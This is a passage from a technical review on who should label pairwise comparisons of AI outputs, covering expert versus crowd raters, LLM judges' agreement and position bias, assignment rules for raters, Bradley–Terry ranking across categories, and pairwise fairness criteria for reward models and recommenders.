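Jha had each of three open-weight language models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing the two answers in both orders. On the pairs where a judge made the same choice both times, all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. For the judge with the largest difference, agreement was 53.8% with the crowd and 46.9% with the experts. For the other two, agreement with the crowd was higher by 5.2 and 3.7 points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans labelled the pairs.

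The lean is small and somewhat fragile. With all pairs included, it shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three 95% intervals touch zero. An earlier run of the second judge, on half as many pairs, also gave an interval that included zero. Answer order and reply format mattered more. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' decisions on 23.7% to 44.6% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, that judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 pairs.

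The lean may arise because the experts' labels contain more random error, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha proposed an explanation of this kind but withdrew it because it predicts that the most consistent judges should lean the most, and the least consistent judge leaned the most. Three judges with overlapping intervals are weak evidence for a trend, so noisier expert labels remain a possible explanation. The lean may also arise because the judges' developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check this without knowing what the training data were.

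Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had suggested the same cause two years earlier in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists took part, and each group judged pairs of answers to 25 prompts in its own field. Ten lay people per field later judged the same pairs. The answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 was the automatic judge. All three models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

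In both dietetics and mental health, GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters 80% of the time, but it agreed with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay raters by the same amount. The specialists agreed with one another on 75% of pairs in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

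These results compare each human group with GPT-4, so they don't show how much the two groups differed from each other. GPT-4's agreement figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers had compared its choice with one combined choice per group on each of the 25 prompts. If so, dietitians and lay raters differed by four prompts in their agreement with GPT-4, and the two groups could have made the same choice on anywhere from 44% to 84% of the prompts. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but 25 prompts are a small sample of a field, however many people judge them.

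### Whether specialists agree more

Specialists often agree more with one another than general raters do, but the evidence is uneven. In *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), five people compared versions of AI-written Chinese drama scripts. Cohen's κ was 0.729 between the two raters with professional drama experience, while Fleiss's κ was 0.558 across all five. However, the professionals are only one of ten pairs of raters, and some pairs will always agree more than the full panel.

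*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a larger gap, in a study where people rated single chatbot replies for three kinds of emotional support. Agreement between the two experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing a problem and 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. For lay raters, the figures were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The researchers used a weighted κ for the experts and an intraclass correlation for the lay raters, and the two groups' figures come from different numbers of items. The two statistics are similar enough that the choice between them is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Averaging helped the lay raters, whose mean ratings agreed with the experts' mean at between 0.41 and 0.53.

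MultiPref does not show whether its experts agreed with each other more than its crowdworkers did. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of pairs, and both pools were unanimous on 27.6%. If unanimity in the two pools were independent, the crowdworkers would have been unanimous on about 55% of pairs. Easy pairs probably produced unanimity in both pools, so the crowdworkers' rate was probably lower than 55% and could be above or below the experts' 49.9%.

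The option to call a tie complicates such comparisons. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) studied comparisons of answers that language models write from retrieved documents. On a sample of 30 items, experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did, though neither group agreed enough to give a reliable vote. The experts also chose "neutral" more often, while the crowdworkers tended to avoid it. If MultiPref's experts also called ties more readily, that could explain part of the 14.4% of unanimous pairs where one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. In those cases, the two pools might have seen the same small difference in quality and disagreed only on whether to record it.

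Higher agreement can also come from shared training. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists mostly agreed in their ratings of conversations, but two of them had trained together. The researchers argue that expert ratings should not be treated as the truth, because the specialists still had reasonable disagreements.

### Whether specialists are right more often

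Measuring raters' accuracy requires a correct answer that does not come from the raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used a task with such answers, in which raters decided whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with language expertise were right 80.8% of the time. Expertise may have helped, but self-reported expertise did not identify the more accurate crowdworkers. The researchers suspect that the crowdwork platform described the expertise too vaguely to pick out people who had studied linguistics.

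A specialist's label is not a safe answer key, because even well-chosen specialists can be unreliable on hard questions. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level researchers checked claims in AI-written reports on questions they had proposed themselves, in areas where they had peer-reviewed publications. They judged only 60.8% of the claims with known verdicts correctly. The researchers had picked out important and risky claims, so the figure does not describe accuracy on ordinary ones. The study also had no lay group, so it does not measure how much the specialists' knowledge helped.

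*Human vs. artificial intelligence* comes closer to the comparison needed. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines. A physician had written one answer in each pair and ChatGPT the other. The beginner preferred the physician-written answer in 69 pairs, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in all 70. But they differed on which answers contained factual errors. The expert reported errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. The expert also reported errors in 12 of the physician-written answers, while the other two reported them in four and five.

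This pattern fits the perceived-quality model, in which a rater can miss many mistakes and still pick the right winner when one answer is much better than the other. With a true gap of 4 instead of 1, the outsider in the earlier example would be right 97% of the time. Expertise should therefore matter most when the outputs are close in quality, as they often are when developers compare two strong models. The study cannot show who was more accurate, though, because the evaluators counted the errors themselves. The expert may have found more real mistakes or applied a stricter standard.

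None of these three studies had specialists and lay people choose between two outputs when the better one was already known. One way to know is to create outputs of deliberately different quality, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did for legal work, but all its raters were lawyers.

### Lawyers and a constructed order of quality

*JudgmentBench* uses 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for each task at three levels. The prompt set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then made 1,530 pairwise judgements and gave 1,539 scores using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that earn or lose points. Each lawyer used only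 one of the two methods on a given task.

For each task, the researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes compared with 4.74 for a rubric score.

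The 0.908 is for the lawyers' combined verdict, which is much more reliable than a single label. Each task had about 17 judgements for every pair of levels, and the combined comparisons put neighbouring levels in the intended order 88.3% of the time. If lawyers erred independently, a majority of 17 would reach that figure even if each lawyer picked the intended winner only about 64% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that lawyers' comparisons contain a signal and recovered the intended order far better than these rubrics did, but not that an individual lawyer's label is usually right.

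A constructed order also doesn't show who was right about a particular pair. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for every task, and a version meant to be excellent isn't always better than one meant to be good. When they checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it preferred the excellent version to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good version to the intermediate one 67 times. A lawyer who chose the supposedly worse version may have judged that pair correctly. The intended order is a reasonable standard for averages but an unreliable one for single labels, so it can't be used to calculate a flip rate.

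The lawyers may also have recognised the levels by their style. The researchers acknowledge that prompts can leave surface differences, which a reader could detect without checking the law. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. Rubrics might do better on such mixed work because they score each quality separately. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, which makes the exercise more credible but doesn't rule out either problem.

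The results by experience are hard to interpret. Comparisons by lawyers with four to seven years' experience correlated with the intended order at 0.737, and those by lawyers with at least 20 years' experience at only 0.224. Smaller groups supply fewer judgements per task, which lowers the correlation, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because lawyers with 12 to 15 years' experience completed slightly fewer tasks than the most senior group and scored 0.549. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have cared about something other than the six qualities in the prompt, in which case the low correlation would reflect their expertise. The most senior group had only seven members, so one or two unusual lawyers could also have produced the result.

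The study had no lay raters, so it cannot show what they would have missed. It also cannot measure agreement on comparisons, because no two lawyers judged the same pair. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their field, and did so up to 22.2% of the time, depending on the task, so the correlation describes specialists who had some say in what they judged.

### Different standards

Specialists and lay people may also disagree because they look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examines conflicting findings in research on creative writing. Ordinary readers have preferred AI-written texts even to work by canonical authors, while literary experts in two 2024 studies preferred professional writers to AI. Those studies used different texts and AI systems, so differences between readers may not fully explain the conflict. But when the researchers grouped readers by the features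 that predicted their judgements, one group, mostly lay readers, prioritised accessible text and rich language. For a publisher who wants to please the general public, these readers' labels may be more useful than a critic's.

In fields such as medicine, it is harder to tell whether raters differ in taste or in knowledge. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists. Professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful, although both groups thought ChatGPT was more empathetic. The lay raters may have valued warmth more, or they may not have noticed weak advice.

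The written explanations that Szymanski and colleagues collected include both factual reasons and judgements about what a patient needs. One dietitian rejected an answer because it made a misleading claim about carbohydrates. One psychologist praised a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. That judgement draws on clinical experience, but another psychologist could reasonably prefer the fuller answer.

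An experiment could separate the two kinds of reason by telling lay raters about the factual errors specialists had found and asking them to choose again. Raters who changed their minds would have lacked knowledge, while those who understood the errors and kept their original choice would be using a different standard. Replacing the second group with specialists would change what the labels measure.

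## How comparisons are assigned to raters

Specialists help only if they receive pairs that suit their expertise. Under random assignment, each pair goes to a rater drawn from the whole pool. Under matched assignment, the developer sends each pair to someone who knows its subject. Under self-chosen assignment, raters pick their own pairs. Many projects mix these rules, for instance by assigning pairs at random but letting raters refuse those outside their field.

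### What each rule gains and loses

Random assignment gives every category the same mix of raters, so a difference in label quality between two categories can't come from a difference in who judged them. It also spreads each rater's habits evenly over the systems. However, it makes labels less accurate, because many pairs go to raters who don't know the subject.

Matched assignment avoids that loss, but only if the developer knows which raters know which subjects. Raters' own descriptions can be a poor guide to this. In the pronoun study, crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English did no better than the rest. Specialists are also scarce and expensive, so a project that uses matched assignment may be able to afford only one label per pair, where random assignment would allow several. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time,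 which is barely worse than a single specialist who is right 92% of the time.

When raters choose their own comparisons, the developer doesn't need records of their expertise, because raters usually have some idea of what they know. But their choices also determine which pairs get labels. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs are clear-cut and raters judge them with 95% accuracy, while the other half are close and raters judge them with 65% accuracy. If raters judge every pair, 80% of the labels are right. If they skip four in five of the close pairs, 90% of the labels are right, even though the raters are no more accurate on either kind of pair. The developer then has few labels on the close pairs, which are the ones that help tell strong systems apart.

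Letting raters skip items has the same effect on a smaller scale. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 15 researchers checked whether citations supported 80 claims in AI-written reports. They could skip claims beyond their expertise, but were asked to avoid skipping where possible so that simple claims would not dominate the results.

### How many labels matching saves

Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many labels a project needs when raters know different subjects. Their tasks are true-or-false questions, but the mathematics also applies to a choice between two AI outputs if one is better. Each task and each rater has one of d types, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on those two types. In the simplest version, all types are equally common, and a rater is right with probability p on tasks of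 their own type and with a lower probability q on all others.

If outsiders do better than chance (q above one half), the number of labels needed per task does not grow with the number of subjects, d. If they guess at random (q equal to one half), the number needed grows in proportion to d even with the best method of combining labels, and in proportion to d² with a simple majority vote.

An example shows where the square comes from. Suppose specialists are right 90% of the time and outsiders 50%. With four subjects, a random rater is right 60% of the time, and a majority needs about 65 labels to be right 95% of the time. With ten subjects, a random rater is right 54% of the time, and the majority needs about 420 labels. An analyst who knew each rater's speciality could ignore the outsiders and rely on three specialists. Finding three takes about 12 random draws with four subjects and 30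 with ten, whereas matched assignment needs only the three specialists' labels.

The saving is much smaller if outsiders know a little. When they are right 65% of the time, a random rater's accuracy never falls below 65%, so 29 independent labels are enough however many subjects there are.

Kim and colleagues also measured specialisation among 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 400 photographs of athletes, 100 from each of four sports, and said whether the athlete was over 30. The researchers classed each worker as a specialist in the sport where they had scored best. Workers were right on 89% to 95% of the questions about the sport they specialised in, and on 45% to 61% of the questions about the others. A worker chosen at random from this group would be right about 62% of the time.

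The own-sport figures are slightly too high, because the researchers used the same answers to classify the workers and to score them. This can't explain much of the gap, since someone who tossed a coin for all 400 answers would, on average, score only about 55% on their best sport. The low scores outside a worker's own sport are more surprising, because a photograph gives some clue to a person's age. A few were below one half, which the model does not allow for. This may mean that outsiders shared mistaken impressions instead of guessing independently.

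In a second test, 50 workers said whether films and series from four genres had come out after 2018. Genre was a poor guide to which titles a worker knew. Workers who did best on romance or thrillers were right on 82% of action titles, while those who did best on science fiction were right on only 50%. A developer who matched raters strictly by genre would have turned away many useful judges of action titles.

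Kim and colleagues assume nobody knows the workers' specialities in advance, so all workers start with the same set of tasks, and an algorithm groups those whose answers tend to agree. In a simulation with 15,000 tasks, 60 workers and four types of worker, the researchers used 200 shared tasks for this stage. With three answers from each type, this raised the average from 12 answers per task to 12.6. The method depends on workers with the same speciality agreeing more often than workers with different ones, so it could also group people who share a bias, such as a preference for long AI outputs.

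### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (March 2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried several assignment rules on AI outputs. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model scores AI-written reports on computer science questions. The model's overall score for a report is the average of four scores, which cover how much of the expected answer the report contains, how relevant its paragraphs are, and whether its citations support its claims.

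The researchers hired four computer scientists and one mathematician as raters. A rater read three reports on the same question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave three pairwise labels.

| How raters got their questions | Questions | Pairs | Raters per pair | Agreement with the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 200 | 600 | 2 | 51.6% |
| Near expert: raters chose questions in or near their field | 20 | 60 | 1 | 65.0% |
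| Deep expert: raters wrote the questions | 25 | 75 | 1 | 57.3% |

Under random assignment, the two raters gave the same label on 55.0% of pairs. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit where only one rater called a tie. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. The figure would make sense with full credit, which would mean the raters named opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

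The two expert settings have no comparable figure. Twenty questions with three pairs each make 60 pairs, and 25 questions make 75, so each pair had one rater. The study therefore cannot show whether matching makes raters agree with one another more often, which a developer would most want to know.

The researchers instead compared the raters with the automatic judge. They had expected greater expertise to reduce noise and raise agreement with the judge, but deep experts agreed less with the judge on overall preference than near experts did. They conclude that the judge can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of the field but not for someone who knows the topic intimately.

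The samples are too small to establish that difference. The near experts agreed with the judge on 39 of 60 pairs and the deep experts on 43 of 75. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 points in the deep experts' favour to 24 points in the near experts' favour, and the actual uncertainty is larger because each ranking produced three labels.

The two settings also differed in that the deep experts judged new questions, the mathematician joined the four computer scientists, and Falcon replaced Elicit, one of the six systems, after the researchers lost access to it. Elicit had caused particular disagreement, since the raters ranked it fifth of six and the judge ranked it second. Excluding it from the random data raises agreement with the judge from 51.6% to 58.9%. Its absence may therefore have raised the deep experts' agreement and hidden part of a real difference between the settings,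 unless Falcon caused similar disagreement.

The rise from 51.6% under random assignment to 65.0% for near experts is larger, but the raters' tasks also differed. Randomly assigned raters only ranked the reports, while raters in both expert settings checked each report's relevance, coverage and citations before ranking the reports. The judge scores these same qualities, so these checks could have brought the raters' preferences closer to the judge's even without better matching.

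Results on the separate criteria were also mixed. Agreement was higher for deep experts than for near experts on relevance (54.7% against 43.3%), but lower on whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%).

A follow-up gives better evidence that close knowledge of a topic changes how people judge. The researchers took 151 cases in which a rater and the judge had disagreed about a passage's relevance, and asked the rater to reconsider. Near experts more often accepted the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the test treated the 151 decisions as independent even though at most five people made them. The deep experts had also written the questions, which could also explain the difference, because someone who asks a question knows which answer they wanted,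 however much they know about the subject.

The choice of pairs mattered at least as much as the choice of raters. In the random setting, raters agreed on 73.1% of pairs comparing the best system with the worst, but on only 55.3% of pairs comparing the two best systems. Separating the effect of the pairs from the effect of the raters would require near experts and deep experts to judge the same pairs.

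### Separating the subject from the raters

Researchers who evaluate machine translation face a simpler version of this problem. Professional translators often score each sentence separately, and some are stricter than others. If a strict rater scores system A and a generous one scores system B, the difference between the raters looks like a difference between the systems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that comparisons between systems are more accurate when the same rater scores each system's translation of a given sentence, since a strict rater then marks down all systems alike.

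In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments to study what affects whether a repeated evaluation would rank the systems in the same order. They looked at how items are allocated to raters, how many ratings each item gets and how raters' scores are adjusted. This test is useful for choosing an assignment rule, but it measures stability, not accuracy. If every repetition uses raters with the same bias, they can produce the same wrong ranking each time.

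Keeping the same rater is easy when several systems translate one text, but much harder across subjects, because few people can judge both legal advice and computer code. If only lawyers rate law and only programmers rate code, the effects of the subject and the raters are confounded, meaning a researcher cannot separate them using the data. Suppose the researcher has trustworthy answers for some pairs and finds that lawyers are right on 90% of law pairs and programmers on 80% of code pairs. Code may be harder to judge, or these programmers may be less careful. To find out, the researcher can ask some raters from each group to judge the other subject.

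| Explanation | Lawyers on law | Programmers on code | Lawyers on code | Programmers on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers are less careful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Code is harder to judge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The matched results are the same in both rows, and only the crossed results differ. If the programmers are less careful, they do worse than the lawyers on average across both subjects. If code is harder, the average across both groups is worse for code than for the other subject.

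Even this design assumes that knowing a subject helps both groups equally. The figures in the bottom row would be the same if the two subjects were equally hard, the lawyers were generally 10 points less accurate, and expertise added 30 points for a lawyer but only 10 for a programmer. Raters who know both fields, such as patent lawyers who used to write software, could show which explanation is right. If they are equally expert in both and do worse on code, code is harder.

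Separating one lawyer's habits from those of the profession requires a different overlap, in which several lawyers judge the same pairs of outputs on law. If one of them often disagrees with the others, the cause is probably that rater rather than the subject.

A developer can run these checks alongside matched assignment. Every pair could go to a specialist, and crossed raters could label a small random sample a second time, with those extra labels not used to choose winners. The sample can't be tiny, because detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy four times out of five takes about 200 independent labels in each of the two groups.

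Raters were confounded with disciplines in *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper evaluated 11 systems that write literature surveys in ten academic disciplines. Its 30 experts, who had doctorates or were completing them, each judged surveys only in their own discipline. Outside computer science, 22 experts made 1,100 comparisons. Business and sociology had four experts each, but biology, physics and psychology had only one each.

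For each discipline, Guo and colleagues measured how well an automatic judge's ranking of survey outlines matched the experts' ranking. The correlation was 1.00 in psychology and 0.70 in business. Psychology outlines may be easier to judge, or the one psychologist's preferences may happen to match the automatic judge's ranking. The study design cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers describe the single-expert results as only indicative.

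The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Guo and colleagues say they calculated each correlation over all 11 systems, but the figures for the nine disciplines are all exact tenths. That would be very unlikely with 11 systems, but five systems can only produce exact tenths. If there were five, one system moving two places would lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.70.

Matching also helps little if specialists don't have time to use their knowledge. The experts' total workload was about 14 hours, including a separate exercise on scoring criteria. That leaves at most 46 seconds per comparison of two long surveys. The ScholarQA-CS2 raters took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports.

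### Connecting the categories

Matched and self-chosen assignment can also make it impossible to rank items across categories, if they leave no cross-category pairs. Suppose that raters have compared recipes with recipes and programs with programs, but never a recipe with a program. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c to every program's score changes none of the differences between compared items. The likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels, is therefore the same for every c. The labels are enough to rank the recipes among themselves and the programs among themselves, but they are equally consistent with every program beating every recipe and with the reverse. More labels of the same kind do not help, however accurate they are.

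All the outputs can be ranked together only if a chain of comparisons links each output to every other. One comparison between a recipe and a program is enough to link the two groups, but not to estimate the constant c. If the program wins, the likelihood keeps rising as c grows, so the best estimate of c is infinite. For a finite estimate, recipes must win some of the mixed comparisons and programs must win others.

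The precision of the constant then depends on the number of mixed pairs. If the scores within each category are well known and 100 mixed pairs between otherwise evenly matched outputs split evenly, the constant is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. A shift of 0.4 changes an even chance of winning to a 60% chance.

The choice of raters for these few pairs matters because any preference they have for a category shifts the constant. The earlier sports specialists, who give every sports video a bonus, choose the sports video 74% of the time when it is paired with an equally good cooking show. If they judge all the mixed pairs, the model raises the score of every sports video by about 1.0 relative to every cooking show, including videos that only appeared in sports pairs. If an equal number of cooking fans with an equally strong bias toward cooking shows also judge those pairs, the two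 biases cancel.

A leaderboard of AI models can avoid the problem without cross-category pairs, because it scores models, not individual outputs. Suppose raters compare models A and B on recipes, and models B and C on programs. Model B links the two categories. Each model has one score for both, so you can't add a constant to the program scores alone. Not every model has to appear in every category, as long as those that appear in several link the rest.

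That score ranks the models but does not show whether A writes better programs than recipes, and neither do separate scores for each category. In *SurveyLens*, every system starts with 1,500 points in each discipline, and each comparison moves points from one system to another, so the average in every discipline stays at 1,500. A system with 1,600 points in physics and 1,550 in sociology is further ahead of its rivals in physics, but its physics surveys are not necessarily better than its sociology surveys.

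A single overall score also depends on how many votes each category receives. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of code comparisons, and B beats A in 70% of law comparisons. If raters choose three code comparisons for every law comparison, A wins 60% overall. With the ratio reversed, B wins 60%. When raters choose their own comparisons, their interests can therefore decide which model leads, even if every judgement is sound.

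## Fairness criteria defined on pairs

Uneven labels can produce a reward model or ranking system that works better for some categories than for others. An obvious remedy is to require equal performance. Algorithmic fairness researchers have defined this requirement in several ways, mostly for groups of people, such as loan applicants of different races. Most of their criteria carry over to pairs of outputs, with categories in place of groups.

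### Equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider a program that approves or rejects loans. Their criterion, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. If Ŷ = 1 stands for approval, Y = 1 for repayment and A for the group, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

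A lender violates equal opportunity if it approves 80 of every 100 good payers in one group and 60 of every 100 in the other. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in every group.

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups, whether or not people repay. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet it by approving good payers in one group and bad payers in another. If the groups repay at different rates, parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which equal opportunity always allows. In their study of 301,536 US credit scores, a lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under parity.

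Checking equal opportunity in lending requires a record of who repaid, and Hardt and colleagues warn that such records may be unreliable or biased. The warning matters more for AI outputs, because a rater's judgement usually takes the place of the repayment record.

### Accuracy for each combination of categories

For rankings, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, but a single figure per category can hide whether the errors are within a category or between categories. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with three items from category A and three from category B. In one case, a system ranks them A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another, it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both times the clicked item is above two of the other five, so accuracy is 2/5. But A1 has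 a cross-category accuracy of 2/3 and a within-category accuracy of 0/2. For B1, which is below every A item and above both other B items, the figures are 0/3 and 2/2.

Narasimhan and colleagues, whose sports and cooking example raised the problem of specialised raters, built on this work a year later. They calculate a separate accuracy for each ordered pair of categories:

A(i > j) = P(f(x) > f(x′) | the label prefers x to x′, x is in category i, x′ is in category j)

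Here f is the model's score. With K categories, these accuracies form a K × K matrix. Their example is a system that ranks restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones, so the cheaper restaurant in each pair counts as better.

| Cheaper restaurant | Pricier one is French | Pricier one is Mexican | Pricier one is Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
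| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The model puts a French restaurant ahead of a Mexican one 68% of the time when the French restaurant is cheaper, but puts the Mexican restaurant first only 61% of the time when that one is cheaper. Mexican restaurants are therefore wrongly ranked second more often. The diagonal, from 0.76 to 0.56, gives the accuracies for pairs within the same category. The averages weight common kinds of pair more heavily than rare ones.

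Narasimhan and colleagues define five criteria on such pairs.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Largest gap in the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise equal opportunity | A(i > j) for every i and j | 0.21 |
| Cross-category equal opportunity | A(i > j) for every i and j that differ | 0.13 |
| Within-category equal accuracy | A(i > i) for every i | 0.20 |
| Marginal equal opportunity | A(i > any category) for every i | 0.10 |
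| Pairwise statistical parity | P(f(x) > f(x′)) for x in i and x′ in j, for every i and j that differ | Depends on prices too |

In the first row, equal opportunity and equalised odds are the same criterion, because putting the better item first also puts the worse item second. In practice, a developer allows a small gap, such as 0.01, or maximises the lowest accuracy instead of requiring equality.

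The marginal version is useful when some cells contain too few pairs to measure, but it can miss a disparity. The model's accuracy averages 60% for both Mexican and Chinese restaurants when they are the cheaper option. When they are the pricier option, its accuracy is 65% for Mexican restaurants and 56% for Chinese ones. The model therefore wrongly picks the pricier restaurant more often when that restaurant is Chinese, and the marginal criterion does not measure this difference.

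Statistical parity requires each category to come first in half of its mixed pairs with any other category. Suppose the French restaurant is the cheaper one in 38% of French–Mexican pairs. The model above then puts the French restaurant first in 0.38 × 0.68 + 0.62 × 0.39 = 50% of them, so it satisfies parity although it gets 36% of these pairs wrong. A perfect model would put the French restaurant first in 38% of them and so violate parity.

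Every criterion except parity measures the model against the labels. In the restaurant example, anyone can check a label against the menu. But when raters supply the labels, a model achieves high accuracy in a cell by agreeing with the raters, even where they are wrong.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models under several fairness constraints. The one they call demographic parity depends on human labels, despite its name, because it equalises across groups the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. When the group is a property of the prompt, such as the sex of the person it mentions, both responses belong to the same group. The constraint is then a version of within-category equal accuracy that uses probabilities instead of counting pairs as right or wrong.

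### A test on a working recommender

Beutel and colleagues tested their measures on a large recommender system at Google. To collect labels, they showed a small share of users two randomly chosen relevant items, in random order, in the second and third positions of the list, and recorded whichever one the user clicked as preferred. The random choice of pairs matters because ordinary click data cover only what the system already recommends.

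Using clicks as labels avoids much of the specialisation problem, because users choose for themselves. Clicks are still imperfect labels, because people also click on things they later regret. The researchers therefore compared only items that had held users' attention equally well after the click.

They compared one sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the rest. They published only the ratio between the two groups' accuracies, not the absolute values. In cross-category pairs, the system was 35.6% more accurate when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup. The advantage was 14.9% in within-category pairs and 8.3% overall.

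The within-category difference arose largely because the subgroup was small and its items resembled one another, which made them harder to rank. After the researchers removed very similar pairs, they found no meaningful difference. It is therefore reasonable to demand equal accuracy within categories only if the pairs in each category are about equally hard, and this may not be true of AI outputs either.

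To reduce the cross-category difference, Beutel and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is the absolute correlation between the category of the clicked item and the amount by which the model scored that item above the unclicked one. The advantage of items outside the subgroup fell from 35.6% to 2.6%, partly because the model became less accurate on those items. The within-category advantage, which the penalty did not target, was 16.7%.

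The original system had placed subgroup items first in mixed pairs about as often as users clicked them. With the penalty, it placed them first more often than users clicked them. This can be a reasonable way to make sure that interested users see the items, but it means that equal accuracy and placement in line with popularity can conflict. Overall engagement stayed about the same in most live experiments, but the subgroup was too small to have affected it much.

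### What to do about unreliable cross-category labels

Narasimhan and colleagues suggest several responses when labels on cross-category pairs are less reliable than those on within-category pairs. The mildest is to constrain the two kinds of pair separately. Accuracies must then match within each kind, but they can be lower for cross-category pairs than for within-category pairs.

This makes sense if labels are equally reliable for every kind of mixed pair. With many categories that is unlikely, since a rater may find a poem and a short story easier to compare than a poem and a tax calculation. Even with two categories, the raters may favour one, as the sports specialists did in the earlier example. The constraint then equalises agreement with labels biased towards that category.

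A developer can instead constrain only the within-category accuracies, which suits the music service mentioned earlier if it never ranks jazz against country. This constraint still assumes that within-category labels are equally good in every category, which the experts' agreement on law and on the arts gives reason to doubt. The proposed training methods also maximise overall accuracy, including accuracy on mixed pairs, so the developer would have to remove those pairs from the objective as well to stop the model learning from their doubtful labels.

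When a system does rank across categories, it can be equally accurate within each category and still have a large disparity in accuracy between cross-category pairs. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on records of US defendants and used it to rank those who did not reoffend above those who reoffended violently. It correctly ordered 73.7% of pairs of Black defendants and 70.1% of pairs of white defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white one who did only 60.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% when the races were reversed. This can happen because, as with the recipes and programs, raising every score in one category leaves the order within it unchanged.

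Parity deals with this by ignoring the labels on mixed pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest it when categories are too different to compare or raters lack the expertise to compare them. With two categories, a developer could train on within-category labels, then add a constant to one category's scores so that each category comes first in half the mixed pairs. Within-category labels can't determine this constant, so parity sets it by assuming that each category should come first equally often.

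Parity assumes that the categories deserve equal placement, which may be reasonable when both passed through the same selection. But if a video site buys its sports coverage from broadcasters and lets anyone upload a cooking show, parity would raise many poor cooking shows above better sports videos. Parity also doesn't require any accuracy on mixed pairs, because a system that orders them by coin toss satisfies it.

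*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes the choice as one between two worldviews. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines them simply. Under "We're All Equal", every group is identical in the quality that matters, even if nobody can measure it directly. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the observed data reflect that quality accurately. Parity fits the first worldview, and label-based criteria fit the second. According to the 2016 paper, a method that is right under one worldview can be unfair or discriminatory under the other.

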